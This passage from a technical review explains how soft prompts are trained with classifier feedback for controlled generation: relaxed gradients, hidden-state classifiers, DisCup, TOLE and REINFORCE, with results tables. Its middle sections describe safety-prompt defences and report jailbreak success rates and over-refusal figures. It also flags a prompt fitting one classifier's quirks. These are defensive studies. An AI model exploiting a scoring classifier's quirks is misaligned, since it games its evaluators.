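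The method also needs a lot of memory. In ordinary generation, a model can discard most of its intermediate results once it has chosen a token. Backpropagation needs these results for every token, because each embedding feeds into all the later ones. Memory use therefore grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, sent gradients along the same path with a 4-billion-parameter model, and had to save memory by keeping only the 256 most likely tokens at each step, recomputing many intermediate results instead of storing them, and limiting the generated text to 64 tokens. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), which studies models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words, notes the strong computational limits of backpropagating through a whole chain of steps and uses reinforcement learning instead. A response from a current assistant can run to thousands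 of tokens, so length is probably the biggest practical obstacle to this kind of training.

### What the temperature does

The table shows the softmax over the three words at two temperatures. The slope, v(1 − v)/τ, is the rate at which a word's entry in v changes with its own logit.

| Word | Logit | v at τ = 1 | v at τ = 0.1 | Slope at τ = 1 | Slope at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 2.0 | 0.574 | 0.993 | 0.245 | 0.066 |
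| fine | 1.5 | 0.348 | 0.007 | 0.227 | 0.066 |
| superb | 0 | 0.078 | 0.000000002 | 0.072 | 0.00000002 |

At a temperature of 1, the classifier would receive a blend of 57% "slow", 35% "fine" and 8% "superb". It was trained on the embeddings of real words, so we don't know how it will respond to such a blend. At 0.1, the blend is 99.3% "slow", which is much safer, but the slope for "slow" is only about a quarter of its value at 1, and the slope for "superb" is almost zero. Even if the classifier scores "superb" much higher, almost none of that signal reaches the prompt.

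Some slopes get steeper as the temperature falls. If two words were exactly tied and all others had negligible probability, the slope would rise from 0.25 at a temperature of 1 to 2.5 at a temperature of 0.1. A low temperature therefore concentrates the training signal on near ties, where the prompt can easily change which word is chosen, and removes it almost everywhere else. Ajwani and colleagues don't report the temperature they used.

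### Gumbel-softmax and straight-through gradients

PPP's softmax approximates always picking the most likely token, so each opening has only one continuation at any point in training. Sampling would produce "superb" about 8% of the time, but PPP would never produce it.

*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) introduced a relaxation that includes the randomness of sampling. It builds on an older sampling method, which draws a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 for each token, adds −log(−log u) to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is then picked with exactly its softmax probability. Gumbel-softmax adds the same noise but replaces the final choice with a low-temperature softmax. The noise doesn't depend on the prompt, so the gradient can pass through as before. In our example, "superb" would have the highest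 total in about one draw in 13, and in those draws the classifier's score for it would affect the gradient.

Choosing the temperature involves the same compromise. Jang and colleagues found that low temperatures give nearly one-hot samples but gradients that vary a lot from sample to sample, while high temperatures give steadier gradients but samples that are further from one-hot. They usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training.

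A straight-through estimator uses different values in the two directions. In the forward pass the classifier receives the exact one-hot vector for the chosen token, so it only ever handles real words. In the backward pass, the calculation proceeds as if the vector had been the soft one. In code this takes one line:

input = hard + soft − stop(soft)

Here the software treats the contents of stop() as a constant. The two soft terms cancel in the forward pass, but only the first contributes a gradient.

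The drawback is that the gradient is biased, meaning that it is wrong on average and not just noisy. Wang and Bui explain why in *Beyond ReinMax* (2026). An exact gradient would require the classifier to score the text once for every token that could have appeared. The straight-through estimator scores it with one token and uses the slope at that point to estimate the other scores, as if the score changed in a straight line from one embedding to the next. A newer estimator, ReinMax, also uses the slope at the other end of the line, which reduces the bias. But in one of Wang and Bui's tests on small generative models, its gradients were noisier, with a standard deviation of 7.4, compared with 2.7 for the straight-through estimator.

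The prompt can also be trained without differentiating the classifier. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, samples complete texts and makes each one more or less likely according to the classifier's score. Its gradient estimate is unbiased, and it works with any classifier, whatever the classifier's vocabulary. However, its variance tends to be prohibitive without careful corrections, according to *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020).

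Nel compared several of these methods for continuing film reviews in a positive tone. He trained a low-rank adapter on Qwen3-4B instead of a prompt, but the gradient passes from the classifier to the generated text in the same way. The classifier's average scores on the test reviews, from 0 to 1, were as follows.

| Method | Test score |
|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax with straight-through gradients | 0.763 |
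| REINFORCE | 0.617 |
| Gumbel-softmax alone | 0.590 |
| PPO (a more elaborate reinforcement learning method) | 0.510 |

The straight-through version also had far steadier gradients than REINFORCE, with a standard deviation of 0.003 against 0.050. Nel's ranking of straight-through above plain Gumbel-softmax is the reverse of what Jang and colleagues had found on images of handwritten digits, where the plain version had a loss of 101.5 against 107.8 in one test. Nel's temperature schedule may explain part of the difference. He planned to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps but trained for only 250, so it was still about 1.8 at the end. At that temperature, the plain version gives the classifier heavy blends of words, while the straight-through version still gives it real words.

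I would also be careful about the comparison with reinforcement learning. The same classifier was used for training and testing, and Nel reports no separate measure of text quality. The straight-through model ended with a KL divergence of about 10 to 12 from the original model, while the REINFORCE model stayed close to the original. Some of the straight-through model's higher score may therefore come from text that suits this particular classifier.

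*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) combines the soft and hard inputs. It uses the gradient during generation in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. For each token, the method mixes the soft embedding with the embedding of a sampled word. The sampled word's weight is the model's uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its prediction divided by the largest possible entropy. For our three words, this weight is 0.81 at a temperature of 1 and 0.04 at 0.1. The reasoning is that a soft embedding is harmless when the model is nearly certain, because it is then close to the embedding of a real word. In experiments with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the mixture outperformed a straight-through method.

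Researchers now also use such gradients to guide reinforcement learning. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses a straight-through link to a frozen reward model, which scores whole responses, to estimate how much each token contributed to the score. It then trains with reinforcement learning, giving more weight to the tokens that seem to matter most.

### How well the method worked on GPT-2

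Ajwani and colleagues tested PPP on four tasks: sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in Yelp reviews, formality, and toxicity. GPT-2 Large generated the text, and the classifier was about a sixth of its size, with 124 million parameters. For each task they trained a prompt on 480 openings and tested it on 64 others, all written by GPT-4. They present PPP as a method for situations with little data. Training the prompt does take little data, but the classifiers needed more, from 4,000 labelled texts for toxicity to 96,000 for formality.

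They chose the settings on the film reviews and reused them for the other tasks. Of the prompt lengths from 10 to 80 vectors, 30 worked best, and the best learning rate was 0.001. Higher rates damaged the text, and lower ones hardly changed the style. They mention no separate validation set, so the film review results may slightly overstate how well the method works.

In one example, the prompt was trained for positive sentiment, and the model had to continue the opening "Our last visit to this restaurant turned out". After one pass through the training data, it continued with "to be a disaster. The food was terrible." By the third pass, the continuation described the visit as better than expected, and by the sixth, as "a great experience".

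The next table gives the style accuracy for each task, as judged by an external classifier, with perplexity in brackets. "Zero-shot" means a written instruction, and "few-shot" means five written examples. Both are weak baselines because GPT-2 had no training in following instructions.

| Method | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | Formality | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 29% (12) | 40% (12) | 20% (8) | 24% (10) |
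| Zero-shot | 43% (13) | 54% (12) | 29% (12) | 30% (14) |
| Few-shot | 52% (32) | 71% (33) | 39% (18) | 36% (26) |
| PPLM | 58% (40) | 57% (49) | 35% (19) | 61% (25) |
| GeDi | 70% (127) | 60% (82) | 76% (43) | 80% (59) |
| PPP, one sample | 61% (25) | 57% (21) | 82% (25) | 59% (26) |
| GPT-2 Large alone, best of three | 54% (33) | 70% (35) | 41% (22) | 60% (25) |
| PPP, best of three | 93% (25) | 92% (20) | 89% (23) | 79% (26) |

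Ajwani and colleagues conclude that PPP significantly outperforms the other methods at controlling style, but that conclusion depends on the last row of the table. With one sample, PPP does worse than GeDi on three of the four tasks, and on Yelp reviews it also does worse than few-shot prompting. Its clearest advantage over GeDi is its perplexity, which is about 40% to 80% lower.

The best-of-three figures are hard to explain. According to the description, the researchers generated three samples and picked the best one by perplexity and diversity. With this selection, style accuracy on film reviews rises from 61% to 93%, and even the model without a prompt goes from 29% to 54%, although neither perplexity nor diversity has any obvious connection with sentiment. That model's perplexity also rises, from 12 to 33, even though the selection is supposed to favour fluent text.

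The numbers look more like the chance that at least one of three samples has the right style. If each sample succeeds 61% of the time, independently of the others, that chance is 1 − 0.39³, or about 94%. For Yelp the same calculation gives 92%, which is exactly the reported figure. The reported figure for formality is 89% instead of the calculated 99%, and for toxicity it is 79% instead of 93%. That could happen if some openings are hard to steer and fail repeatedly. I am only guessing that style played a part in the selection, but if it did, the last row describes a system that writes three texts and uses a classifier to choose between them, so it needs the classifier after training too. I think the single-sample results are the right ones to compare with the other methods, since the study describes no selection step for those methods.

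With only 64 test openings, the single-sample results are also quite uncertain. For a style accuracy of 61%, the standard error is √(0.61 × 0.39/64), or about 6 percentage points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 73%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/192, so there may have been three judgements per opening. If those were independent, the interval would narrow to about 55% to 68%, but three texts from the same opening are probably similar.

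The margin of error for the difference between two methods is about 16 points with 64 independent judgements and 9 or 10 with 192. GeDi's 21-point lead on toxicity exceeds both margins. Its 9-point lead on film reviews and PPP's 6-point lead on formality don't clearly exceed either. The 14-point deficit to few-shot prompting on Yelp falls between the two. The gains over the unprompted model are mostly much larger, at 18 to 62 points, so it is fairly safe to say that training with the classifier's gradient gave the prompt some control over style, but PPP's ranking against GeDi is much less clear.

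The researchers also trained prompts for sentiment and formality on a broader set of 4,800 general openings, with 320 for testing. Style accuracy rose steadily as they increased the prompt from 25 to 150 vectors. It also rose with model size, from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, as Lester and colleagues had found for prompt tuning in general.

### Classifying hidden states instead of text

Relaxations are needed only when the classifier takes generated text as input. The frozen model's hidden states are differentiable functions of the prompt, so a classifier that takes them as input can pass back an exact gradient. If it uses the hidden state just before the response begins, training needs no generated text.

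Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, used this approach to improve safety prompts, the written instructions that tell a chat model to avoid harmful answers. They first examined how these prompts affect the hidden states of eight 7-billion-parameter models. They had GPT-3.5 write 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that shared a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence and how to dispose of recyclable materials. The models' hidden states separated the two kinds of question well even without a safety prompt. Adding one didn't make the separation much clearer, but it moved the hidden states toward refusal, often for harmless questions too.

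Their method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), tries to move the two kinds of question in opposite directions. It takes the top-layer hidden state of the last input token and reduces it to four numbers, using the directions in which the states vary most. On these numbers the researchers fit a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict how often the model refuses. They had measured this by sampling 20 responses to each question. They then turn the written safety prompt into trainable vectors. For a harmful question the main loss is

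−log σ(f(x) − f(x₀))

where f is the classifier's logit for refusal, x is the hidden state with the trained prompt, x₀ is the state with the original prompt, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). At the start the two states are equal and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the prompt moves the state two units towards refusal, the loss falls to 0.13. For a harmless question the same move would raise it to 2.13. A second classifier, which predicts harmfulness, contributes a similar loss. There is also a penalty for changing the state in directions that the four numbers don't cover.

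Zheng and colleagues compared DRO with ordinary prompt tuning, which they trained on example responses to the same 200 questions. The figures are averages over the eight models, with training starting from Llama 2's official safety prompt.

| Measure | No prompt | Written prompt | Prompt tuning | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests (AdvBench) | 49.4% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
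| Complied with harmful requests (MaliciousInstruct) | 46.9% | 9.8% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Complied when the request had an attack string attached | 54.1% | 13.3% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| Win rate on ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval) | 65.9% | 62.5% | 56.3% | 63.5% |

DRO also reduced refusals of harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%, so it didn't simply make the models refuse more. However, about four fifths of the average improvement over the written prompt on AdvBench comes from one early Mistral model, which went from complying with 62% of the requests to 6%. Most of the other models already complied with very few.

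Removing the refusal term from the loss left compliance on AdvBench at 10.0%, practically the same as with the written prompt. Making harmful and harmless questions easier to tell apart therefore does little by itself to change the model's behaviour. Without the penalty on other changes, the models remained safe, but their win rate on ordinary instructions dropped to 52.6%.

The quality of a hidden-state classifier, like that of a text classifier, depends on its examples. When the researchers replaced the harmful questions with commands, the classifier could partly rely on the difference in format, and the win rate after training was 59.0% instead of 63.5%. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) reports a more serious weakness in linear classifiers on the hidden states of Llama-3-8B. They ranked a harmful input above a harmless one 98.2% of the time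 on a clean test but didn't generalize to unfamiliar kinds of attack. Zheng and colleagues' test with attack strings is only limited evidence that such classifiers do generalize, because the strings had been optimized against a single model, Llama 2, without the trained prompt.

Refusal suits this method because a model usually refuses in its first few words, and the hidden state likely shows signs of the refusal before the model generates them. The tone of a long review probably depends more on words the model hasn't generated yet. For attributes like this, the classifier would have to predict how the text will turn out, which is harder than judging the finished text.

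Later work has combined the hidden-state loss with others. *Sysformer* (2025) trains a small network that adapts the embeddings of the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) to each request, while the language model stays frozen. Its loss includes a term that separates the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests, and terms that directly raise the probability of a fixed refusal to harmful requests and of suitable answers to the rest.

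Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Reminder*, did something similar for models that take images as well as text. They noticed that a model under attack often begins a harmful answer before it detects the danger, so they trained a prompt of four vectors to insert partway through a response. In training, the prompt follows the beginning of a harmful answer, and the main loss raises the probability of a refusal from that point. Another loss raises the probability of normal answers to harmless questions. The classifier is again a logistic regression, on the last layer's hidden state at the final prompt vector. They trained it together with the prompt and gave its loss a weight of only 0.2.

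For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the researchers measured how often attacks succeeded with and without the classifier's loss in the prompt's training.

| Attack | No defence | Without classifier loss | With classifier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep (harmful text inside an image) | 79.7% | 9.1% | 1.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench (harmful content in images) | 72.1% | 14.0% | 3.9% |
| Adversarially altered images | 98.1% | 7.3% | 3.1% |

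The example responses account for most of the improvement, but the classifier's loss removes more than half of what is left. Separating the hidden states achieves little by itself, but here the other losses already teach the model what to do in each case, and a clearer separation presumably helps it tell the cases apart.

Tang and colleagues also use the classifier after training. It checks the hidden state every 16 tokens, and the system inserts the prompt only when the estimated probability of harm exceeds 0.9. This keeps the prompt out of most harmless conversations but makes generation about 10% slower. Not every model kept its normal performance with this protection. Qwen2-VL-7B's score on a test of general ability fell from 59.0 to 55.8, and its refusals of normal requests rose from 1.4% to 4.6%. The researchers acknowledge that a suitable threshold can be hard to choose and that they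 haven't tested the method against adversarial text.

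## Training the prompt on classifier-scored next tokens

### Prompts tuned on labelled text

A soft prompt can learn an attribute without any gradient from a classifier. The simplest way is to collect texts that already have the attribute and tune the prompt to predict them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Tailor*, did this with the smallest GPT-2 and restaurant reviews from Yelp. For each attribute they took 30,000 sentences and trained 128 vectors, equal to 0.08% of the model's parameters, to minimize the ordinary language-modelling loss:

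L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | P, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here P is the prompt and xₜ is the sentence's t-th token. The prompt reached a style accuracy of 93.8% for sentiment and 83.9% for the kind of food (Mexican, American or Asian), compared with 98.0% and 87.5% for full fine-tuning. With only 150 training sentences, the prompt was more accurate than full fine-tuning on sentiment, at 89.3% compared with 85.3%.

Yang and colleagues also combined two attributes by placing one prompt after the other. Without further training, this gave 87.9% for sentiment and 64.5% for food, and the prompt nearer the text had a stronger effect. Adding another set of trained vectors between the two prompts and the text raised the figures to 93.0% and 81.3%.

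The loss rewards every regularity in the training text, including those unrelated to the attribute. Given the opening "Once upon a time", the model with the negative-sentiment prompt described a dinner that arrived cold. Zhang and Song measured this effect with prompts tuned on film reviews. They gave the model openings from web pages on many subjects and counted the outputs that contained any of ten common review words, such as "film", "director" and "audience". These words appeared in 69.6% of outputs with the positive-sentiment prompt and 56.6% with the negative-sentiment prompt. For example, an opening about doctors who treat Medicaid patients continued with "a segment that's not well represented elsewhere in the film". With Zhang and Song's own method, DisCup, the rates were 3.2% and 3.0%. These are probably close to the natural rate, since the rates for PPLM and GeDi were also between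 3% and 4%.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*, found the same fault and tried to correct it. They trained one prefix on reviews with the wanted sentiment and a general prefix on all the reviews, then combined the two sets of logits during generation to reduce the influence of whatever the prefixes shared. The score for the wanted sentiment rose from 71.9 to 80.3, but the score for the unwanted topic fell only from 90.6 to 84.8. Generation took almost twice as long because the model had to run once with each prefix.

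Separately trained prompts have another weakness, which is that they never see what to avoid. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, therefore trained opposing prefixes together. To the ordinary loss they added

L_d = −log [p(x|y) / Σ p(x|y′)]

where p(x|y) is the probability of the text x with the prefix for its true label y, and the sum runs over the prefixes for all labels. This is the formula that GeDi uses to score tokens during generation, turned into a training loss. Each prefix now has to make its own texts likelier than the rival prefix does. On openings chosen to provoke toxic text, 57.4% of GPT-2 Medium's outputs were toxic. Ordinary prefix-tuning reduced this only to 51.7%, but the added loss brought it down to 21.7%. For negative sentiment, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 79.9%. A shared topic largely cancels out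 of the ratio, but the ordinary loss remains, with a weight of 0.8 against 0.2, and it still rewards the topic. One of the published samples starts with "The book" and turns to a film within a dozen words.

### How DisCup works

Zhang and Song changed what the prompt learns to predict. Their training text is still a set of film reviews, but they ignore the sentiment labels at this stage and use the reviews only as contexts. They apply the following procedure at each position in a review.

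1. The frozen model reads the text so far, without the prompt, and proposes its k most likely next tokens.
2. The classifier reads the text so far with each candidate c attached and returns a score d(c), its estimated probability of the attribute.
3. Two softmax functions over the candidates, with a temperature α, turn the scores into weights: s(c) = softmax(d(c)/α) and s′(c) = softmax((1 − d(c))/α).
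4. The frozen model reads the same text with the prompt in front, and gradient descent adjusts the prompt to reduce the sum of two losses:

L_like = −Σ s(c) · log p(c | P, text so far)

L_unlike = −Σ s′(c) · log [1 − p(c | P, text so far)]

The likelihood term raises the probability of candidates that the classifier scores highly, and the unlikelihood term lowers the probability of those it scores worst. Training then moves to the next position in the review as written, regardless of which candidate scored highest.

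The three continuations of "The film was" from the background section can serve as candidates, with a temperature of 0.1.

| Next word | Base probability | Score d | Weight s | Weight s′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.952 | 0.0002 |
| fine | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.047 | 0.004 |
| awful | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.996 |

The likelihood term depends almost entirely on the probability of "great", and the unlikelihood term almost entirely on the probability of "awful". Before the prompt has any effect, the losses are 1.57 and 0.36, a total of 1.92. If training moved the three probabilities to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the total would fall to 0.24.

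Raising the probability of "great" already lowers that of the other words, but here the unlikelihood term shifts the strongest downward push from the most probable of them, "fine", to the worst, "awful". This follows from Zhang and Song's gradient analysis, which treats each weight as either 0 or 1. With the likelihood term alone, the downward push on each other word's logit equals that word's probability, which is 0.5 for "fine" and 0.3 for "awful". Adding the unlikelihood term doubles the push on "awful" to 0.6 and reduces the push on "fine" to 0.29.

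No gradient passes through the classifier. The candidates, scores and weights depend on the review and the frozen model but not on the prompt, so gradient descent treats them as constants. The gradient runs only from the prompted model's next-token probabilities back to the prompt, as in ordinary prompt tuning. This avoids the soft embeddings and long chains of generated tokens that the gradient methods need. The classifier need not share the model's vocabulary, because a program can turn each candidate into plain text before the classifier scores it.

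DisCup has to run the classifier separately for each candidate token, but only during training. With 70 candidates per position, a 20-token review takes 1,400 classifier runs, although the results could be stored and reused in later passes through the data.

Ordinary prompt tuning trains the prompt to predict the next word of the review, which is often about films, so the prompt also learns film vocabulary. DisCup avoids this by taking its targets from words the frozen model would plausibly have written anyway, with the classifier choosing among them by sentiment. The classifier favors a word like "director" only if that word makes the text look more positive.

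This keeps the text only loosely near the model's normal output, because the weights ignore how likely each candidate was. A candidate ranked 70th counts as much as the one ranked first if the classifier scores them equally. In the example, the target distribution from Bayes' rule gives "great" a probability of 0.36, while DisCup's likelihood term aims at 0.95. The experiments also used temperatures far lower than 0.1, with 0.005 for positive sentiment and 0.01 for negative sentiment and toxicity. At 0.005, a lead of 0.01 in the classifier's score multiplies a candidate's weight by 7.4, so the training target is often a single token. Ten vectors probably can't reproduce such an extreme choice at every position, which may partly explain why the text remains readable.

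### Results on sentiment and toxicity

Zhang and Song used GPT-2 Large as the frozen model and a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small as the classifier. The prompts had 10 vectors, or 12 for negative sentiment. During training, a small recurrent network generated these vectors to make optimization more stable. Longer prompts were harder to optimize and could do worse.

The sentiment test used 5,000 neutral, 2,500 negative and 2,500 positive openings, with up to 20 tokens generated after each. In the table, "opposing" means that the opening had the opposite sentiment to the target. The FUDGE-style system uses the same kind of classifier as DisCup, but applies it during generation rather than during training. Accuracies are percentages, and the last column gives perplexity for the positive and negative targets.

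| Method | Positive, neutral opening | Positive, opposing | Negative, neutral opening | Negative, opposing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt tuning | 78.08 | 40.88 | 73.20 | 49.28 | 38 / 40 |
| GeDi | 86.01 | 26.80 | 91.27 | 60.43 | 124 / 139 |
| DExperts | 94.46 | 36.42 | 96.23 | 64.01 | 61 / 67 |
| FUDGE-style guidance | 96.92 | 56.04 | 98.76 | 66.84 | 229 / 266 |
| DisCup, likelihood only | 91.58 | 49.92 | 90.64 | 60.80 | 44 / 37 |
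| DisCup | 94.98 | 64.96 | 93.64 | 68.76 | 49 / 46 |

DisCup does far better than plain prompt tuning in every setting. Its advantage over DExperts comes mainly from turning negative openings positive, where it leads by 28.5 points. From neutral openings, the two are about equal for positive sentiment, and DExperts is ahead for negative sentiment. Zhang and Song suspect that the fine-tuned expert models in DExperts are biased. The unlikelihood term adds about 3 points from neutral openings and 8 to 15 from openings of the opposite sentiment, but it somewhat worsens perplexity.

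The perplexity comparison slightly favors DisCup, which sampled each token from the 10 most likely while the baselines kept their own sampling settings. When Zhang and Song sampled from the 30 most likely tokens, DisCup's perplexity for positive sentiment rose from 48 to 76.6, above that of DExperts, while its accuracy fell only to 93.6%. They also kept the checkpoint with the best control from each training run, without saying which data they used to choose it.

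For toxicity, they trained the prompt on 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic comments and tested it on 10,000 harmless openings. An outside classifier gave the outputs an average toxicity score of 0.064, compared with 0.086 for DExperts and 0.108 for a prompt tuned only on non-toxic comments. The higher score for the prompt tuned only on non-toxic comments fits Qian and colleagues' finding that clean examples do little to train a prompt to steer away from unwanted text. Removing the unlikelihood term made little difference on this task, raising the score from 0.064 to 0.066.

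Five people also rated 80 of the sentiment texts, 20 from each of four systems, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Method | Sentiment | Fluency | Fits the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL (a model trained with control codes) | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Plain prompt tuning | 5.3 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| DExperts | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| DisCup | 7.8 | 6.9 | 7.1 |

With 20 texts per system, the differences in fluency could easily be due to chance. The lead in sentiment is larger but somewhat surprising, because the rated openings were neutral or already leaned towards the target, and the automatic scores of DisCup and DExperts hardly differ on neutral openings.

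Using more candidate tokens gives stronger control but less fluent text, because the classifier can then pick words to which the frozen model assigns low probability. Zhang and Song chose 70 candidates for positive sentiment and 110 for negative sentiment and toxicity. Training the prompt takes little data once the classifier exists. With unlabelled web text instead of film reviews, 1,000 samples gave competitive control and more than 5,000 gave the best results.

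In the timings from the background section, the prompt slowed generation by only about a fifth. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, likewise found DisCup faster than GeDi and PPLM on their own hardware, at 0.50 seconds per text compared with 2.84 and 37.42. They also reported that DisCup took 0.9 gigabytes of storage for each sentiment. Ten vectors of 1,280 numbers need only about 51 kilobytes, so the stored files must contain much more than the prompt.

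Their study is also the best check on DisCup's accuracy, because it reran 12 systems with the same openings and three sentiment classifiers. Zhang and Song's evaluation classifier was trained on film reviews from the same collection as their training classifier, which could have inflated their results. In the rerun, DisCup scored 92.2% on the neutral openings, against an average of 94.3% in the original. Over all the test sets, it scored 89.1% with a classifier trained on Yelp reviews and about 93% with the two trained on film reviews, so the inflation seems small. DisCup came second for sentiment control, but its fluency was poor. Its perplexity of 117.5 was worse than the 98.9 for GeDi, which had looked much less fluent than DisCup in the original comparison.

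The rerun's result for DExperts, 50.5% instead of 95.4%, is less believable. A system with no steering would score about 50% when half the targets are positive and half negative. DExperts also took only 0.19 seconds per text, less than DisCup, although it should have been running three models of the same size. Its expert models most likely had no effect in that run.

### Where token scores fall short

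An ordinary sentiment classifier learns from complete reviews, but DisCup applies it to fragments. After "I expected the film to be", the word "awful" gets a low score even if the sentence would have ended with "but I loved it". For this reason, Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's classifier on the beginnings of texts. The mismatch may matter less than it seems, at least for short texts. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of classifier in a related method and found that the ordinary kind did about as well.

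A harder problem is that the score reflects only the text so far. The quickest way to raise it is to add a word with strong sentiment immediately, and some of DisCup's outputs read as if the prompt had learned to do this, such as the negative continuation "Between the bad weather and bad luck (or bad luck)". A better score would estimate how the finished text will turn out on average, which is called a value function in reinforcement learning. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a scorer of this kind in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, but they use it during generation rather than to train a prompt. In principle, its score could replace the classifier's in DisCup with no other change to the procedure.

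The softmax also causes a problem because it responds only to differences between scores. At a temperature of 0.01, scores of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94. Training therefore promotes the best candidate just as strongly when all of them are bad, and the unlikelihood term penalizes one even when all of them are good. Where sentiment hardly depends on the next word, the prompt is trained on small and possibly meaningless differences in the classifier's output.

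The method can't promote a word that isn't among the frozen model's candidates. Zhang and Song acknowledge that a poor base model would supply awkward candidates and the prompt would learn to produce them. They also found it hard to apply the method to tasks such as describing a table, where the text has to convey particular facts. The prompt is trained only on contexts that people wrote, but in use the model has to continue its own text, including any early mistakes.

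### Rewarding the change in the score

Li and colleagues kept DisCup's starting point, a short prompt for GPT-2 Large and a GPT-2 Small classifier, but let the prompted model write its own continuations in training. Their method, TOLE, rewards each token according to how much it changed the classifier's probability:

reward = σ(probability after the token − probability before it)

where σ is the same function as in the DRO loss. If "great" raises the probability of positive sentiment from 0.5 to 0.9, its reward is 0.60. A following "and" that changes nothing gets 0.50, so it earns no credit for the sentiment that "great" supplied. Without σ, the rewards for a whole text would add up to the classifier's final probability minus its initial one. TOLE therefore comes close to dividing a verdict on the finished text among its tokens. It also needs only one classifier score per generated token,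 where DisCup needs one for each of 70 or more candidates.

Reinforcement learning then makes tokens with higher rewards more likely. To keep the prompt from fitting the classifier's quirks, Li and colleagues sort the rewards into intervals and add random noise within each one, which preserves large differences between rewards but randomizes small ones. A KL penalty limits how far the model's output distribution moves from the original, and another term encourages variety.

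On the same kind of sentiment test, TOLE reached 97.2% for positive sentiment from neutral openings and 69.4% from negative ones, with a perplexity of 17. The study compares this with 91.6% and 49.9% for DisCup, but those are Zhang and Song's figures for the version without the unlikelihood term. Compared with the full version, TOLE's lead from negative openings is about 4 points, not 19.5. The improvement in perplexity is much larger, and may come largely from the KL penalty, which DisCup lacks.

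TOLE's update still multiplies each token's gradient by that token's own reward, without adding the rewards of later tokens, so a word that sets up a good ending gets no credit for the ending.

Other researchers have changed either the fixed prompt or the token scores used to train it. *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) goes back to using the classifier during generation, to readjust a prefix before every token. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) keeps the prompt fixed during generation but learns it from the behaviour of a safer reference model. Alfarra and colleagues judge complete responses, so they don't need to score fragments.

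## Training the prompt on verdicts about whole responses

Many classifiers, including guard models, classify only finished text, and their vocabulary may differ from the generator's. An online moderation service may return only a label. Such a verdict can still train a soft prompt in two ways. Policy gradient methods use it as a reward and train the prompt to make high-scoring responses more likely. Distillation uses it to build a better-behaved teacher, then trains the prompt to reproduce the teacher's responses.

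### The policy gradient for a soft prompt

Let q(y|x, P) be the probability that the frozen model with soft prompt P writes the response y to the request x, and let R(y) be the classifier's score. The aim is to maximize the average score:

J(P) = Σ q(y|x, P) · R(y)

The sum runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it directly. But the gradient of log q is the gradient of q divided by q, which means that

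∇J = Σ q(y|x, P) · R(y) · ∇log q(y|x, P)

This is an average over the prompted model's own responses. REINFORCE estimates it by sampling a few responses and averaging R(y) · ∇log q(y|x, P). The second factor is the gradient that ordinary prompt tuning would use if y were a training text. REINFORCE is therefore prompt tuning on the model's own output, with each response weighted by its score. If the score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, only the responses that passed contribute to the gradient.

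The classifier contributes only the number R(y), so a program or a person could replace it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same cycle for training all of a model's weights, with a reward model scoring the responses.

REINFORCE has high variance partly because classifier scores are never negative, so it raises the probability of every response it samples, and only slightly more for the better ones. The usual remedy is to weight each response by R(y) − b, where b is a baseline. This doesn't change the gradient on average, because the probabilities sum to 1, which makes the average of ∇log q zero. A convenient baseline is the average score of the other responses to the same request, which Lambert calls the leave-one-out baseline.

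Suppose a model can answer a complaint in only two ways, warmly or curtly, and one number θ in the prompt controls which. The probability of a warm reply is σ(θ), currently 0.5. The classifier scores warm replies 0.9 and curt ones 0.7. The gradient of log q with respect to θ is 0.5 for a warm reply and −0.5 for a curt one. The true gradient of the average score is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.05. The table shows what two samples would give.

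| Two samples | Chance | Estimate without baseline | Estimate with leave-one-out baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both warm | 1/4 | 0.45 | 0 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Both curt | 1/4 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Without the baseline, two curt samples make curt replies more likely, because 0.7 is a positive reward. The baseline prevents the estimate from ever having the wrong sign and cuts its standard deviation by more than 80%. Reducing the standard deviation that much by sampling alone would take 32 times as many responses.

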